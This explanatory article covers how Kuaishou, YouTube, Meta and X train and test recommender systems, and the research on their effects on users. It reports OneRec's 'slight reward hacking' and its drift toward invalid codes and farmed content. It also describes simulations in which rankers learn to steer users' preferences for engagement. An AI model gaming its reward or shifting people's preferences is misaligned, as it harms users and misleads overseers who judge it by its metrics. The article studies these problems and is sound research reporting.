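In another trial, the engineers changed how they generated training videos, which raised the average predicted chance of a view by 5.6%. That score was meant to increase time spent in the app, but that barely changed, going from 1.51% above the old system to 1.56%. The engineers blamed a poorly defined reward and called the result "slight reward hacking".

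Reward training also made OneRec produce more invalid codes, meaning codes that match no video. Such codes exist because there are far more possible codes than videos. Lowering the probability of poorly scored videos also lowered the probability of many valid codes to the level of invalid ones, and the share of valid codes fell below 50%. The engineers then added a reward for valid codes. When they checked only the five most probable codes out of 128, OneRec learned to make those five valid, but the share of valid codes among all 128 rose and then fell. When they checked five random codes instead, the share rose to 95%.

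Content farms produce clipped and reused videos of uneven quality. OneRec also showed more of these videos than the old system had, unless engineers filtered its output. The team cut the reward for them whenever their share passed a set limit, and their exposure then fell by 9.6% while watch time held steady. Predicted reactions had not been enough to limit these videos, so people at the company had to decide what share was acceptable.

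Kuaishou tested version 1 for a week on 5% of its traffic. With the reward model picking the best of OneRec's candidates, time in the app rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite. Seven-day lifetime, which measures how much people keep using the app over a week, rose by 0.05% and 0.08%. Without the reward model's selection, OneRec only matched the old system on time in the app, with gains of 0.01% and 0.06%, and likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among candidates, as rankers have always done.

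For someone who spends two hours a day on Kuaishou, 0.54% is about 39 seconds a day. Across 400 million people, that would add up to more than four million hours a day. *PSG* gives 0.1% as the usual threshold for adopting a new model.

The retention figures are less certain. *SWIM* (2026) reports another week-long test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic, in which seven-day lifetime rose by 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%). If OneRec's figures are about as precise, its effect on whether people come back is very small, and the size of that effect is uncertain.

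### Version 2: rewards from play time

In August 2025 Kuaishou described a second version that learns from recorded reactions instead of predicted ones. The engineers chose play time as the main signal because it is available for nearly every video, whereas likes and comments are rare. Play time also correlates closely with the company's main measures, time in the app and seven-day lifetime.

Raw play time would favour long videos, so the engineers compare like with like. They sort a user's past videos into ranges of length that widen as the videos get longer. For a new video, they look up the past plays in the same range and calculate

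q = past plays that were no longer than this one / all past plays in the range

A batch of training data contains plays by many users. The quarter of plays with the highest q get a reward of +1. Any play where the user pressed "dislike" gets −1, however long the video played, and the rest get 0.

The numbers in this example are invented. One user has watched ten videos that are 16 to 32 seconds long, for 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 15, 18, 22 and 25 seconds, and ten that are 64 to 128 seconds long, for 3, 5, 8, 10, 14, 20, 30, 45, 70 and 100 seconds. In this batch, q has to be above 0.75 to reach the top quarter.

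| New video | Length | Played for | q | "Dislike" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance clip | 20 s | 19 s | 0.8 | No | +1 |
| Bicycle repair | 100 s | 40 s | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Street argument | 90 s | 75 s | 0.9 | No | +1 |
| Joke | 25 s | 5 s | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| Prank | 28 s | 24 s | 0.9 | Yes | −1 |

The dance clip earns a reward and the repair lesson does not, although the user spent twice as long on the lesson. The street argument earns +1 whether the user enjoyed it or watched in dismay. Skipping the joke does not produce a negative reward, because only the dislike button does that. Because q is relative to each user's own past, roughly a quarter of any user's plays will tend to earn +1 even if the whole feed has become worse.

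The next table gives the main live results. Each test lasted a week and covered 5% of traffic. Version 1's figures are relative to the old recommender, and version 2's are relative to version 1.

| Change | Version 1, Kuaishou | Version 1, Lite | Version 2, Kuaishou | Version 2, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.54% | +1.24% | +0.47% | +0.74% |
| Seven-day lifetime | +0.05% | +0.08% | +0.07% | +0.03% |
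| Watch time | +1.98% | +3.28% | +1.37% | +0.76% |
| Likes | +2.43% | +1.49% | +3.92% | +5.39% |
| Comments | +5.27% | +3.20% | +5.39% | +5.01% |

Likes and comments rose along with watch time in both versions. Version 2's gains can't all be attributed to the new reward, because the engineers had also redesigned the network. Version 1 used nearly 98% of its computing to read the user's history. The redesign cut total computing by 94%, and version 2 could use a much longer history.

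In the main test, version 2 handled only about a quarter of the requests from its group. Kuaishou also set up a separate group, with 1% of traffic, in which version 2 handled every request. Comments in that group rose by 29% on Kuaishou and 17% on Lite, but views of new videos without an established audience fell by 45% and 37%, and the recommendations became more tightly clustered. The engineers call this "a critical challenge". It resembles the gardening example, in which a feed without exploration kept showing what had already done well. The first people harmed are those who post, because newcomers need early views to find an audience.

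### Learning from its own recommendations

By version 2, OneRec was serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so its engineers had records of how people reacted to the videos it chose. They used the play-time reward to train two models on about the same number of examples. One learned only from videos the old recommender had shown, and the other also learned from videos OneRec had shown. Changes are relative to version 1.

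| Change | Kuaishou, old system's videos only | Kuaishou, OneRec's included | Lite, old system's videos only | Lite, OneRec's included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Watch time | +1.05% | +0.65% | +0.40% | +0.10% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% | −2.23% | +0.58% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% | −0.53% | +4.96% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% | −4.86% | +5.07% |

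When OneRec was trained only on reactions to videos the old system had recommended, watch time rose but likes and comments fell. Adding reactions to OneRec's own recommendations reversed the fall in both and increased time in the app, though watch time rose less. The engineers see this as a model improving itself through user feedback. A plausible reason for the difference is that the old system's records contain few reactions to videos that only OneRec would have recommended, so a model trained on them alone can't learn which of its own recommendations put people off.

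The sizes of these effects are unreliable. When the engineers ran the set-up with OneRec's own videos again in another comparison, comments on Kuaishou rose by 0.9% instead of 6.4%. The change of direction is better supported because it appeared in both apps.

That second comparison tested the play-time reward against version 1's reward model, using the new network for both. On Kuaishou, the gains in time in the app were similar, at 0.30% with play time and 0.27% with the reward model. Comments rose by 0.9% with play time and 15.5% with the reward model, whose P-Score includes predicted comments. Each model improved most on what its reward measured. Combining the two rewards raised comments by 8.8% and time in the app by 0.28%, but Kuaishou used only play time and dislikes in the main test of version 2, to keep the system simple.

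### Play time as a proxy

The version 2 engineers write that rewards based on user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking", but elsewhere they say only that such feedback reduces the risk.

Their claim holds for one kind of reward hacking. In version 1, OneRec could raise its score by finding videos that the reward model overrated, even if nobody would have watched them. A reward based on recorded play time prevents this, because a real person has to keep watching.

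But play time is a stand-in for what the user values. As with the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, people may keep watching something they would rather stop watching. A video that teases a surprise ending could earn +1 from viewers who feel cheated when they see it. The dislike button would catch some of these cases, but only if people press it. The engineers list as a related limitation that they assume a long play now leads to long-term satisfaction, and that the model does not optimise for long-term value directly.

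In the trial with only the old system's videos, watch time on Kuaishou rose by 1% while comments fell by 5%, which shows that play time can rise while other signs of interest fall. This doesn't prove that viewers were worse off, because some comments are quarrels, as on X, and a feed with fewer quarrels might be better. Kuaishou could learn more by asking people whether they were glad to have seen a video, but its published OneRec tests report only what users did. Seven-day lifetime comes closest to measuring satisfaction, but people also return to apps out of habit.

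### Notifications and clickbait

Kuaishou also uses a generative recommender to choose its push notifications, the alerts that draw people back to an app. In *HGenPush*, Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first trained it on which notifications people clicked. They write that click data alone didn't capture the quality of the videos and led to clickbait. They don't say how much, but YouTube had a similar problem when it ranked videos by clicks.

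The remedy was to look at what users did after the click. The system takes up to 50 videos that a user watches in the following session and scores each one by fixed rules.

| What the user does with the video | Points |
|---|---|
| Plays it for long enough to count, opens the author's profile or lingers in the comments | +2 |
| Likes it, shares it, comments or follows the author | +1 |
| Leaves after a short play | −2 |
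| Presses "dislike" | −5 |
| Reports it | −10 |

Each video's points are added together, so one that the user plays properly and likes gets 3, and one that the user quickly leaves and marks as disliked gets −7. Training then compares each total with the average for the session, so the recommender becomes less likely to choose a 2-point video if most of the others earned 3.

Unlike OneRec's version 2, this system penalises short plays, which should discourage videos that disappoint viewers right away. But it still rewards attention more than approval, since lingering in the comments counts twice as much as a like.

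In a live test, adding these rewards raised the rate at which people shared the recommended videos by 7.6% and the rate at which they watched to the end by 0.9%. The click rate also rose slightly, so if the rewards reduced clickbait, they did so without lowering the click rate. The finished system, which also recommends authors, increased the number of people using Kuaishou each day by 0.18%, or about 700,000 people on a base of 400 million.

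### Later versions of OneRec

Kuaishou's later work has tried to make the recommender reason before it chooses. The first such models wrote out their reasoning but gained no clear advantage from it. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from June, describes a successor that did better with written reasoning than without. For each line of reasoning the model produces several video codes, and a code earns a reward only if it matches something the user really went on to engage with. The reward for a match is

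reward = (m − 1) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of codes and m is the number of different first tokens among them. If eight codes have five different first tokens, a match earns 4/7, or about 0.57. If all eight share the same first token, it earns nothing. The reward thus still teaches the model to copy what people do, but it also pays for variety.

Predicting an individual's choices remains difficult. In one test, the engineers gave each model 64 guesses at the next videos a user would engage with, based on that person's activity across Kuaishou's services. OneReason got at least one right for 2.4% of users. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so for 0.24%, though it had to describe each video in words, and a search then matched the description to a video.

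Kuaishou used OneReason in advertisements for local services, where revenue rose by 8.2% in a ten-day test. *OneLatent* (2026) replaces written reasoning with internal calculation, which needs less computing. In a September 2026 test, it raised advertisers' spending by 5.2% in part of the same business, and Kuaishou has since extended it to all production traffic. Both tests measured earnings, so they can't show whether users found the recommendations more useful.

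Other work addresses the shortage of views for new videos. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a version of OneRec for Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, in which separate components choose candidate videos for watch time, for sharing and for getting new videos seen, each with a fixed quota. Compared with ordinary OneRec, the measure for new videos rose by 2.1%, time in the app by 0.37%, and the number of users who came back after seven days by 0.19%.

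## YouTube: does a recommender change its viewers?

YouTube began ranking videos mainly by time watched in 2012. It has since added surveys about whether viewers found a video worth their time, and a ranking system that accounts for what viewers do long after a click. When later viewing counts towards the reward, a recommender can increase that reward by changing what viewers want.

A recommender can change people's exposure (the videos they are shown) and their habits, such as how long they watch and which topics they return to. It might even change their preferences, so that they would choose differently whatever feed they were given. For example, someone who watches more football because the feed offers more of it has changed a habit, but if they also start looking for football elsewhere, their preferences may have changed too.

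### From clicks to surveys

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and put them on one "Trending" page, which drew few viewers. Its later recommendations relied on clicks. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube compared this to suggesting a television programme because many people had flicked past it while changing channels. It made time watched the leading signal instead. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 YouTube post. The company also had a commercial reason to want longer viewing. People were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the company noted at the time that the average household also watched several hours of television a day.

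Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described the neural networks that YouTube was using by then. A summary with the same title, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), explains that the ranking network predicts watch time by giving each click a weight equal to the time watched. A showing without a click has a weight of one. The network then learns to estimate

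total minutes watched / showings without a click

Clicks are rare, so the ratio of watch time to unclicked showings is close to the average watch time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a misleading thumbnail and gets 50 clicks of one minute each, which gives 50 minutes over 950 unclicked showings, or 0.05. The other gets 20 clicks of five minutes each, which gives 100/980, or 0.10, so it ranks higher.

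By 2019 the ranker had several goals. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) divides them into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. The engineering paper itself, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), also deals with the selection bias that arises when people click on a video partly because the old ranking put it near the top.

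YouTube accepts that not all watch time is equal, and gives the example of staying up late watching random videos. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. Engineers hold back some real answers to check the predictions. The company doesn't say in its post how accurate the predictions are.

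Even an accurate survey would miss a change in preferences, because viewers report what they think now. Someone who had acquired a taste for flat-earth videos from recommendations could truthfully give them five stars. YouTube itself uses the example of flat-earth videos to explain why it doesn't rely on satisfaction alone. Human reviewers judge a sample of videos, a model extends their judgements to the rest, and the ranker demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules.

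### PLUM: candidates from a language model

YouTube now finds some of its candidates with PLUM, a generative recommender (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025). Like Kuaishou's OneRec, PLUM produces a short code for each video it recommends, but it starts from Gemini, Google's language model. Engineers add the video codes to Gemini's vocabulary, then train the model further on a mixture of watch histories and text about videos, such as titles and speech transcripts, so that it learns to connect the codes with words.

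They then train it on clicks, using

loss = −r × log P(code of the clicked video | the viewer's history and situation)

Here r is a hand-designed reward for the click. The paper doesn't give its formula but mentions signals of engagement and satisfaction. To save computation, the engineers use r to decide which clicks to include in training, then give those clicks equal weight. PLUM thus combines imitation and reward in one step, because it learns to copy viewers' clicks from a sample that favours the ones YouTube values.

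In live tests, the engineers added PLUM's candidates to the existing pool. For a fair comparison, they gave the best older model the same number of extra places.

| Change from adding PLUM | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Click rate | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

PLUM also recommended a wider range of videos than the older model. The videos that made up 95% of its recommendations included 2.6 times as many different long videos and 13 times as many different Shorts. A generative recommender therefore doesn't have to favour established hits, although OneRec did when it handled every request. But PLUM only supplies candidates, and another system decides which of them viewers see first.

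### Rewards that arrive later

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a ranker that YouTube launched to increase "long-term user satisfaction". Unlike X's ranker, it learns how to combine its predictions from records of what viewers went on to do. It adds up the rewards from a series of visits, counting each one a little less than the one before:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

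The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the system gives to later rewards. In an invented example, the reward is minutes watched and γ is 0.9. A viewer would watch a comedy sketch for ten minutes, with no later effect. The same viewer would watch the first lesson of a chess course for eight minutes, but would then take up chess and watch two extra minutes on every later visit. Those extra minutes are worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18, so the lesson scores 26 and the sketch 10. If γ were zero, only the immediate minutes would count, and the system would choose the sketch.

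The viewer may be glad to have discovered chess, but the sum would be just as high if the eight-minute video began a conspiracy series that had the same effect on later viewing.

YouTube's ranker sorts videos by

score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

where P(leave) is the chance that the viewer gives up on the page on reaching that video. The lift is the total reward expected after a click, minus the total expected if the viewer leaves without clicking. The engineers subtract the second amount because someone who leaves the homepage may come back later through search. For exploration, the ranker also moves a random candidate to the top now and then.

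A ranker like this doesn't need a model of persuasion to promote videos that change people's interests. If people who click on a video, such as a chess lesson, watch more afterwards, the video's estimated lift goes up. The reason they watched more isn't in the records. The lesson may have made them interested in chess, or they may have clicked because they were already taking it up. In the second case, the ranker would promote the lesson without having changed anyone's interests.

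Optimising for watch time over a longer period can also protect viewers. YouTube says that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted sensational tabloid videos. If that figure is right, its ranker had been promoting videos that held people briefly but led them to watch less later, and a ranker optimised over a longer period would place such videos lower.

### The argument that recommenders shift preferences

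Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in the book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks can do better by making people more predictable than by learning what they like. Russell later worked on the problem with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The argument needs four premises:

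- The reward includes what people do later, or something else in the training process selects for it.
- What people watch now affects what they will want later.
- Some of the resulting preferences bring the system more reward, because they are easier to predict, because more videos satisfy them or because they are stronger.
- Training can find the recommendations that lead people there.

If all four hold, training favours steering, even though nobody at the company intends it. The change is harmful only if people would object to it or it leaves them worse off. Standard engagement measures can't show whether either is true. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that completely overwrote a person's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

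The premise about later behaviour holds for YouTube's ranker. Viewing very likely shapes taste too, since people come to like music and sports by being around them. The other two premises are much less certain. A small drift in one person's interests over months is hard to detect among the other reasons people watch more or less, and a ranker may gain far more by matching videos to existing tastes. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

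### Simulations of steering

Training can reward steering even when each learner learns only from immediate rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, first showed this in a small game. A program that cooperates in one round loses half a point immediately and gains a full point in the next round. Programs that learned only from the current round's points almost never cooperated, as the researchers intended. The researchers then trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward for each round had not changed.

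A company that runs several versions of a ranker and keeps the one that retains the most users is doing something similar, but more slowly. Its ranker could in principle come to steer people even if every version learned only from immediate clicks.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Showing an article always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Adding the copying step made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with less than 60% accuracy, however, the copying step was associated with less drift, so only the more accurate ones gained from changing their readers. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game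 but did little on the news site.

Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained on long-term engagement. They represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near either of two points on the circle. Users could also drift towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers scored what users consumed by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

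| Value of what users consumed, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest on engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. It had driven most users to one region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. The last column shows a recommender that the researchers also trained on the other two measures, which lowered its engagement somewhat. Because of that training, it was bound to improve on those measures to some extent. Neither measure is an ideal standard, since people's tastes can change for good reasons and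 a feed that kept them fixed would also do harm.

In both studies, the researchers built the possibility of steering into the simulation. Krueger and colleagues made users' interest in content grow each time it was shown, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the recommender would benefit from manipulation. The simulations show that the argument is coherent and that ordinary training methods can produce a recommender that steers its users. They don't measure how strong the effect is on YouTube, where the size of each influence is unknown.

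### The dispute over rabbit holes

The best-known worry about YouTube's recommender is that it leads viewers down a "rabbit hole", step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. YouTube denies that this happens. It says that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than round-earth ones. Neither claim rules out rabbit holes, because a personalised recommender can show such videos to the few people who do find them engaging.

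YouTube also reports that after it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching the ones recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This is good evidence that the ranking affects what viewers see. It also means that studies from after 2019 provide little evidence about the system that critics first complained about.

A viewer's history mixes the recommender's choices with the viewer's own, which makes it hard for outside researchers to isolate the recommender's effect. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, separated the two with automated accounts modelled on the histories of nearly 88,000 real users. Several bots first watched the same videos as a given user, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the videos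 the user had gone on to watch, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real user had, and the difference was largest for users who watched a lot of it. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the player adapted within about 30 videos, while those on the homepage took longer.

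In this test, YouTube pulled people towards the middle compared with what they chose for themselves. But a bot has no tastes that a video could change, so the test could not show whether recommendations change viewers' tastes. The real users' choices, which the comparison counts as their own preferences, may also partly reflect years of earlier recommendations.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 for *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels*. A small group accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels. These viewers tended to have scored high on racial and gender resentment in earlier surveys, and they usually subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels. This is evidence against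 the idea that YouTube was leading large numbers of unsuspecting viewers to extremism in 2020. The study can't show how the subscribers first found the channels, or whether recommendations in earlier years played a part.

Neither study changed what real people saw. Liu, Hu and colleagues did so in *Short-term Exposure to Filter-bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (*PNAS*, 2025), which reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube, using real videos and recommendations, and showed some people a balanced mix and others a slanted or increasingly extreme one. They recorded about 31,000 actions on the site and asked participants about political issues such as the minimum wage. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' opinions.

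The *PNAS* experiments are the most direct evidence against rapid persuasion by recommendations. However, the researchers stress that participants used the site only briefly and that an academic experiment can't reliably detect very small effects, while Russell's argument concerns small changes that build up over months. An experiment that altered X's feed for several weeks did find a shift in political opinions. The *PNAS* researchers also deliberately slanted the recommendations, so they tested whether a slanted feed persuades people but not whether a ranker would learn to slant one.

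### One person's variety and everyone's

A recommender could change viewers without making anyone extreme, by narrowing what they watch or making them more alike. Earlier research often found that recommenders widen each person's choices but make choices across the population less varied. If a shop recommends the same coffee to everyone, each customer may try something new while the shop's overall sales become less varied.

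In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, users' choices narrowed over time. The results matched the pattern in this earlier research only when the team compared users who relied on recommendations to different degrees. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all of it. With the Last.fm data, users who relied more on recommendations each spread their listening more evenly. With the Amazon data, one recommender raised the coefficient for total purchases from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance, and purchases of coffee grew while those of less popular items shrank.

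The apparent gain for individuals is doubtful because the measure covers only items a person has already consumed, so it improves when someone divides their time more evenly between familiar artists. Under one recommender, popular Last.fm artists gained almost no new listeners. The effect on the population also depended heavily on the method. Recommending items similar to past choices sent more people to obscure artists, while other methods favoured what was already popular. The researchers simulated the later choices of about 1,000 shoppers and 366 listeners, so these results can't show which way YouTube's own recommender pushes viewers.

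### A reminder to go to sleep

The clearest field evidence that a recommender's learning can change people's habits comes from another app, a large Chinese short-video platform. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed an experiment run there in 2022. The company had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and time for bed. For a random tenth of users, the ranker gave these videos a small bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others during the campaign week and the eight weeks after it.

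About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. The treated group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. then rose by 14.75% relative to the control group, and its total use rose by 2.2%, or a little over two minutes a day for the average user. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The ranker had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The reminders produced new reactions, which the ranker used to choose better videos after the campaign ended. Games, anime and sport took up more of the treated users' feeds, while books, cars and news took up less. The topics that grew most were those that celebrity fans had already tended to see. The effect on how often people played the videos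 they were offered didn't follow this pattern, which makes it less likely that the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content. The reminders didn't change viewing of live streams, which come from outside the short-video feed.

The random assignment shows that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers did not observe the ranker updating its estimate of any user's tastes. The share of celebrity videos in the feed rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share of games rose by almost 4%, which is odd if the ranker had learned that users liked celebrities. The researchers also point to larger effects among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but those differences were not statistically significant. The effect is surprisingly large for one short video, so the experiment needs repeating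 elsewhere.

If this explanation is right, the ranker found a preference that people already had and served it more effectively, at an hour when many of them might have preferred to be asleep. This differs from the steering Russell warned about, because people's habits changed for weeks without their tastes having to change. Anyone testing a well-being feature on a feed would have to keep measuring its effects after the ranker has learned from people's reactions to the feature.

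### Exposure, habits and preferences

YouTube's 2019 demotions and the sleep experiment both show that changing the ranking changes what people see. The sleep experiment also gives good evidence of a lasting change in habits, although on a different app. There is much less evidence about preferences. The *PNAS* experiments found little movement in political opinions after brief use, and the studies of bots and browsing didn't measure how anyone's tastes developed. A slow shift remains possible, but no field study described here has found a recommender learning to produce one.

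A direct test would randomly assign viewers to rankers that look ahead by different amounts, and keep them there for months. Everyone would then get the same varied feed, so differences in what the groups chose could no longer come from what they were offered. If the groups still chose differently, and the viewers whose ranker looked furthest ahead had become the easiest to predict, Russell's argument would have real support. Only a platform could run this test at scale, and it would also need to ask the viewers whether they welcomed the change.

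## Facebook, Instagram and X: what happens when the ranking is switched off or on

Researchers can test how a feed's ranking affects people by switching it off for some of them. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did this during the 2020 American election and found no detectable change in people's political attitudes. In 2023, a group independent of X switched the ranking off for some X users and on for others who had not been using it. Switching it off changed little, as in the Meta study, but switching it on changed some of the users' opinions.

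In November 2026 Australia passed a law meant to let users refuse a ranked feed. It is unclear whether people want that choice, because experiments, company figures and polls give conflicting results.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Andrew Guess and colleagues published the Meta experiment in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the United States. For three months from late September 2020, randomly chosen participants had a chronological feed while the rest kept the usual ranked one.

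People with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. On both apps, they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with a politically mixed audience.

Surveys found no significant difference between the groups in how polarised they were on political issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics.

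Bagchi and colleagues criticised the study in a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit misinformation, and these overlapped with the experiment. The critics estimated that the changes cut misinformation's share of what users viewed by about a quarter, so the people who kept the ranked feed were using a version that limited misinformation more than usual. Guess and colleagues stood by their results and replied that they had already warned in their paper that another period, or another version of the algorithm, might give different results.

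Because people were assigned at random, the comparison is still valid for the feeds they had that autumn. The dispute is about how far the results apply to an ordinary month. The criticism most weakens the finding that ranking protected people from untrustworthy sources, since Meta had just adjusted the ranking to do that. The emergency measures might also help explain why attitudes did not change, if they made the two feeds more alike. But the later experiment on X also found no change after switching the ranking off, and it ran in a summer without a national election.

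### X in 2023

In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological Following feed and the ranked For You feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used this setting and was run without the company's help.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, during which the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 completed. The surveys were an average of seven weeks and a day apart.

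Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% had used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched the ranking on for some people, switched it off for others and left the rest as they were. Among people who had started on the same feed, the researchers compared those assigned to the ranked feed with those assigned to the chronological one. In the second survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

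The next table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative views, more partisanship and hostility, or lower wellbeing.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
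| All policy and news views combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the table, only the first five effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant. An effect of 0.12 is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. The 95% confidence interval for the combined measure runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a third of 0.12 or nearly twice as large.

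A shortage of data does not explain the lack of effect from switching the ranking off. That comparison had 3,759 people, three times as many as the comparison for switching it on. If removing the ranking undid its influence, the combined measure should have fallen by about 0.12, but it rose by 0.02.

The table shows the pattern in some of the individual answers. The priorities it lists are issues that Republicans tend to put first, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

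| After seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Ranking switched on | Ranked throughout | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
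| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

People whose ranking was switched on ended up with views close to those of people who had used the ranked feed all along. The two groups' views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were almost identical. Seven weeks seem to have been enough for the newcomers to catch up, after which neither more nor less exposure to the ranked feed made much difference. But people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't, so part of the match may be a coincidence.

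Ranking had no detectable effect on the gap between how warmly participants said they felt towards Democrats and towards Republicans. When Milli and colleagues questioned Twitter users earlier the same year, people felt worse about the other side straight after reading ranked political tweets. Either such feelings fade, or seven weeks of them have too little effect to detect against loyalties that people have held for years. A feed can still shift feelings about the parties if someone designs it to. In an experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, other researchers did this by moving hostile partisan posts up or down within X's ranked feed.

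### What the ranked feed contained

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. A language model, Llama 3, labelled the posts by political leaning and by the kind of account they came from, and human annotators checked samples of the labels.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
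| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But the ranking boosted conservative posts more, and they made up a larger share of the ranked feed for both Democrats and other users. The biggest change was that the ranked feed contained fewer than half as many posts from news outlets. It also contained more posts from activists and entertainers.

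Posts in the ranked feed had also drawn far more reactions, averaging 13,212 likes against 2,781, as expected from a ranker trained to predict reactions. The reason conservative posts did better is less clear. X's owner may have had an influence, and the researchers say their results depend partly on the owner's preferences. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking, introduced in 2016, already favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company. Another possible explanation is that conservative posts drew more reactions. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

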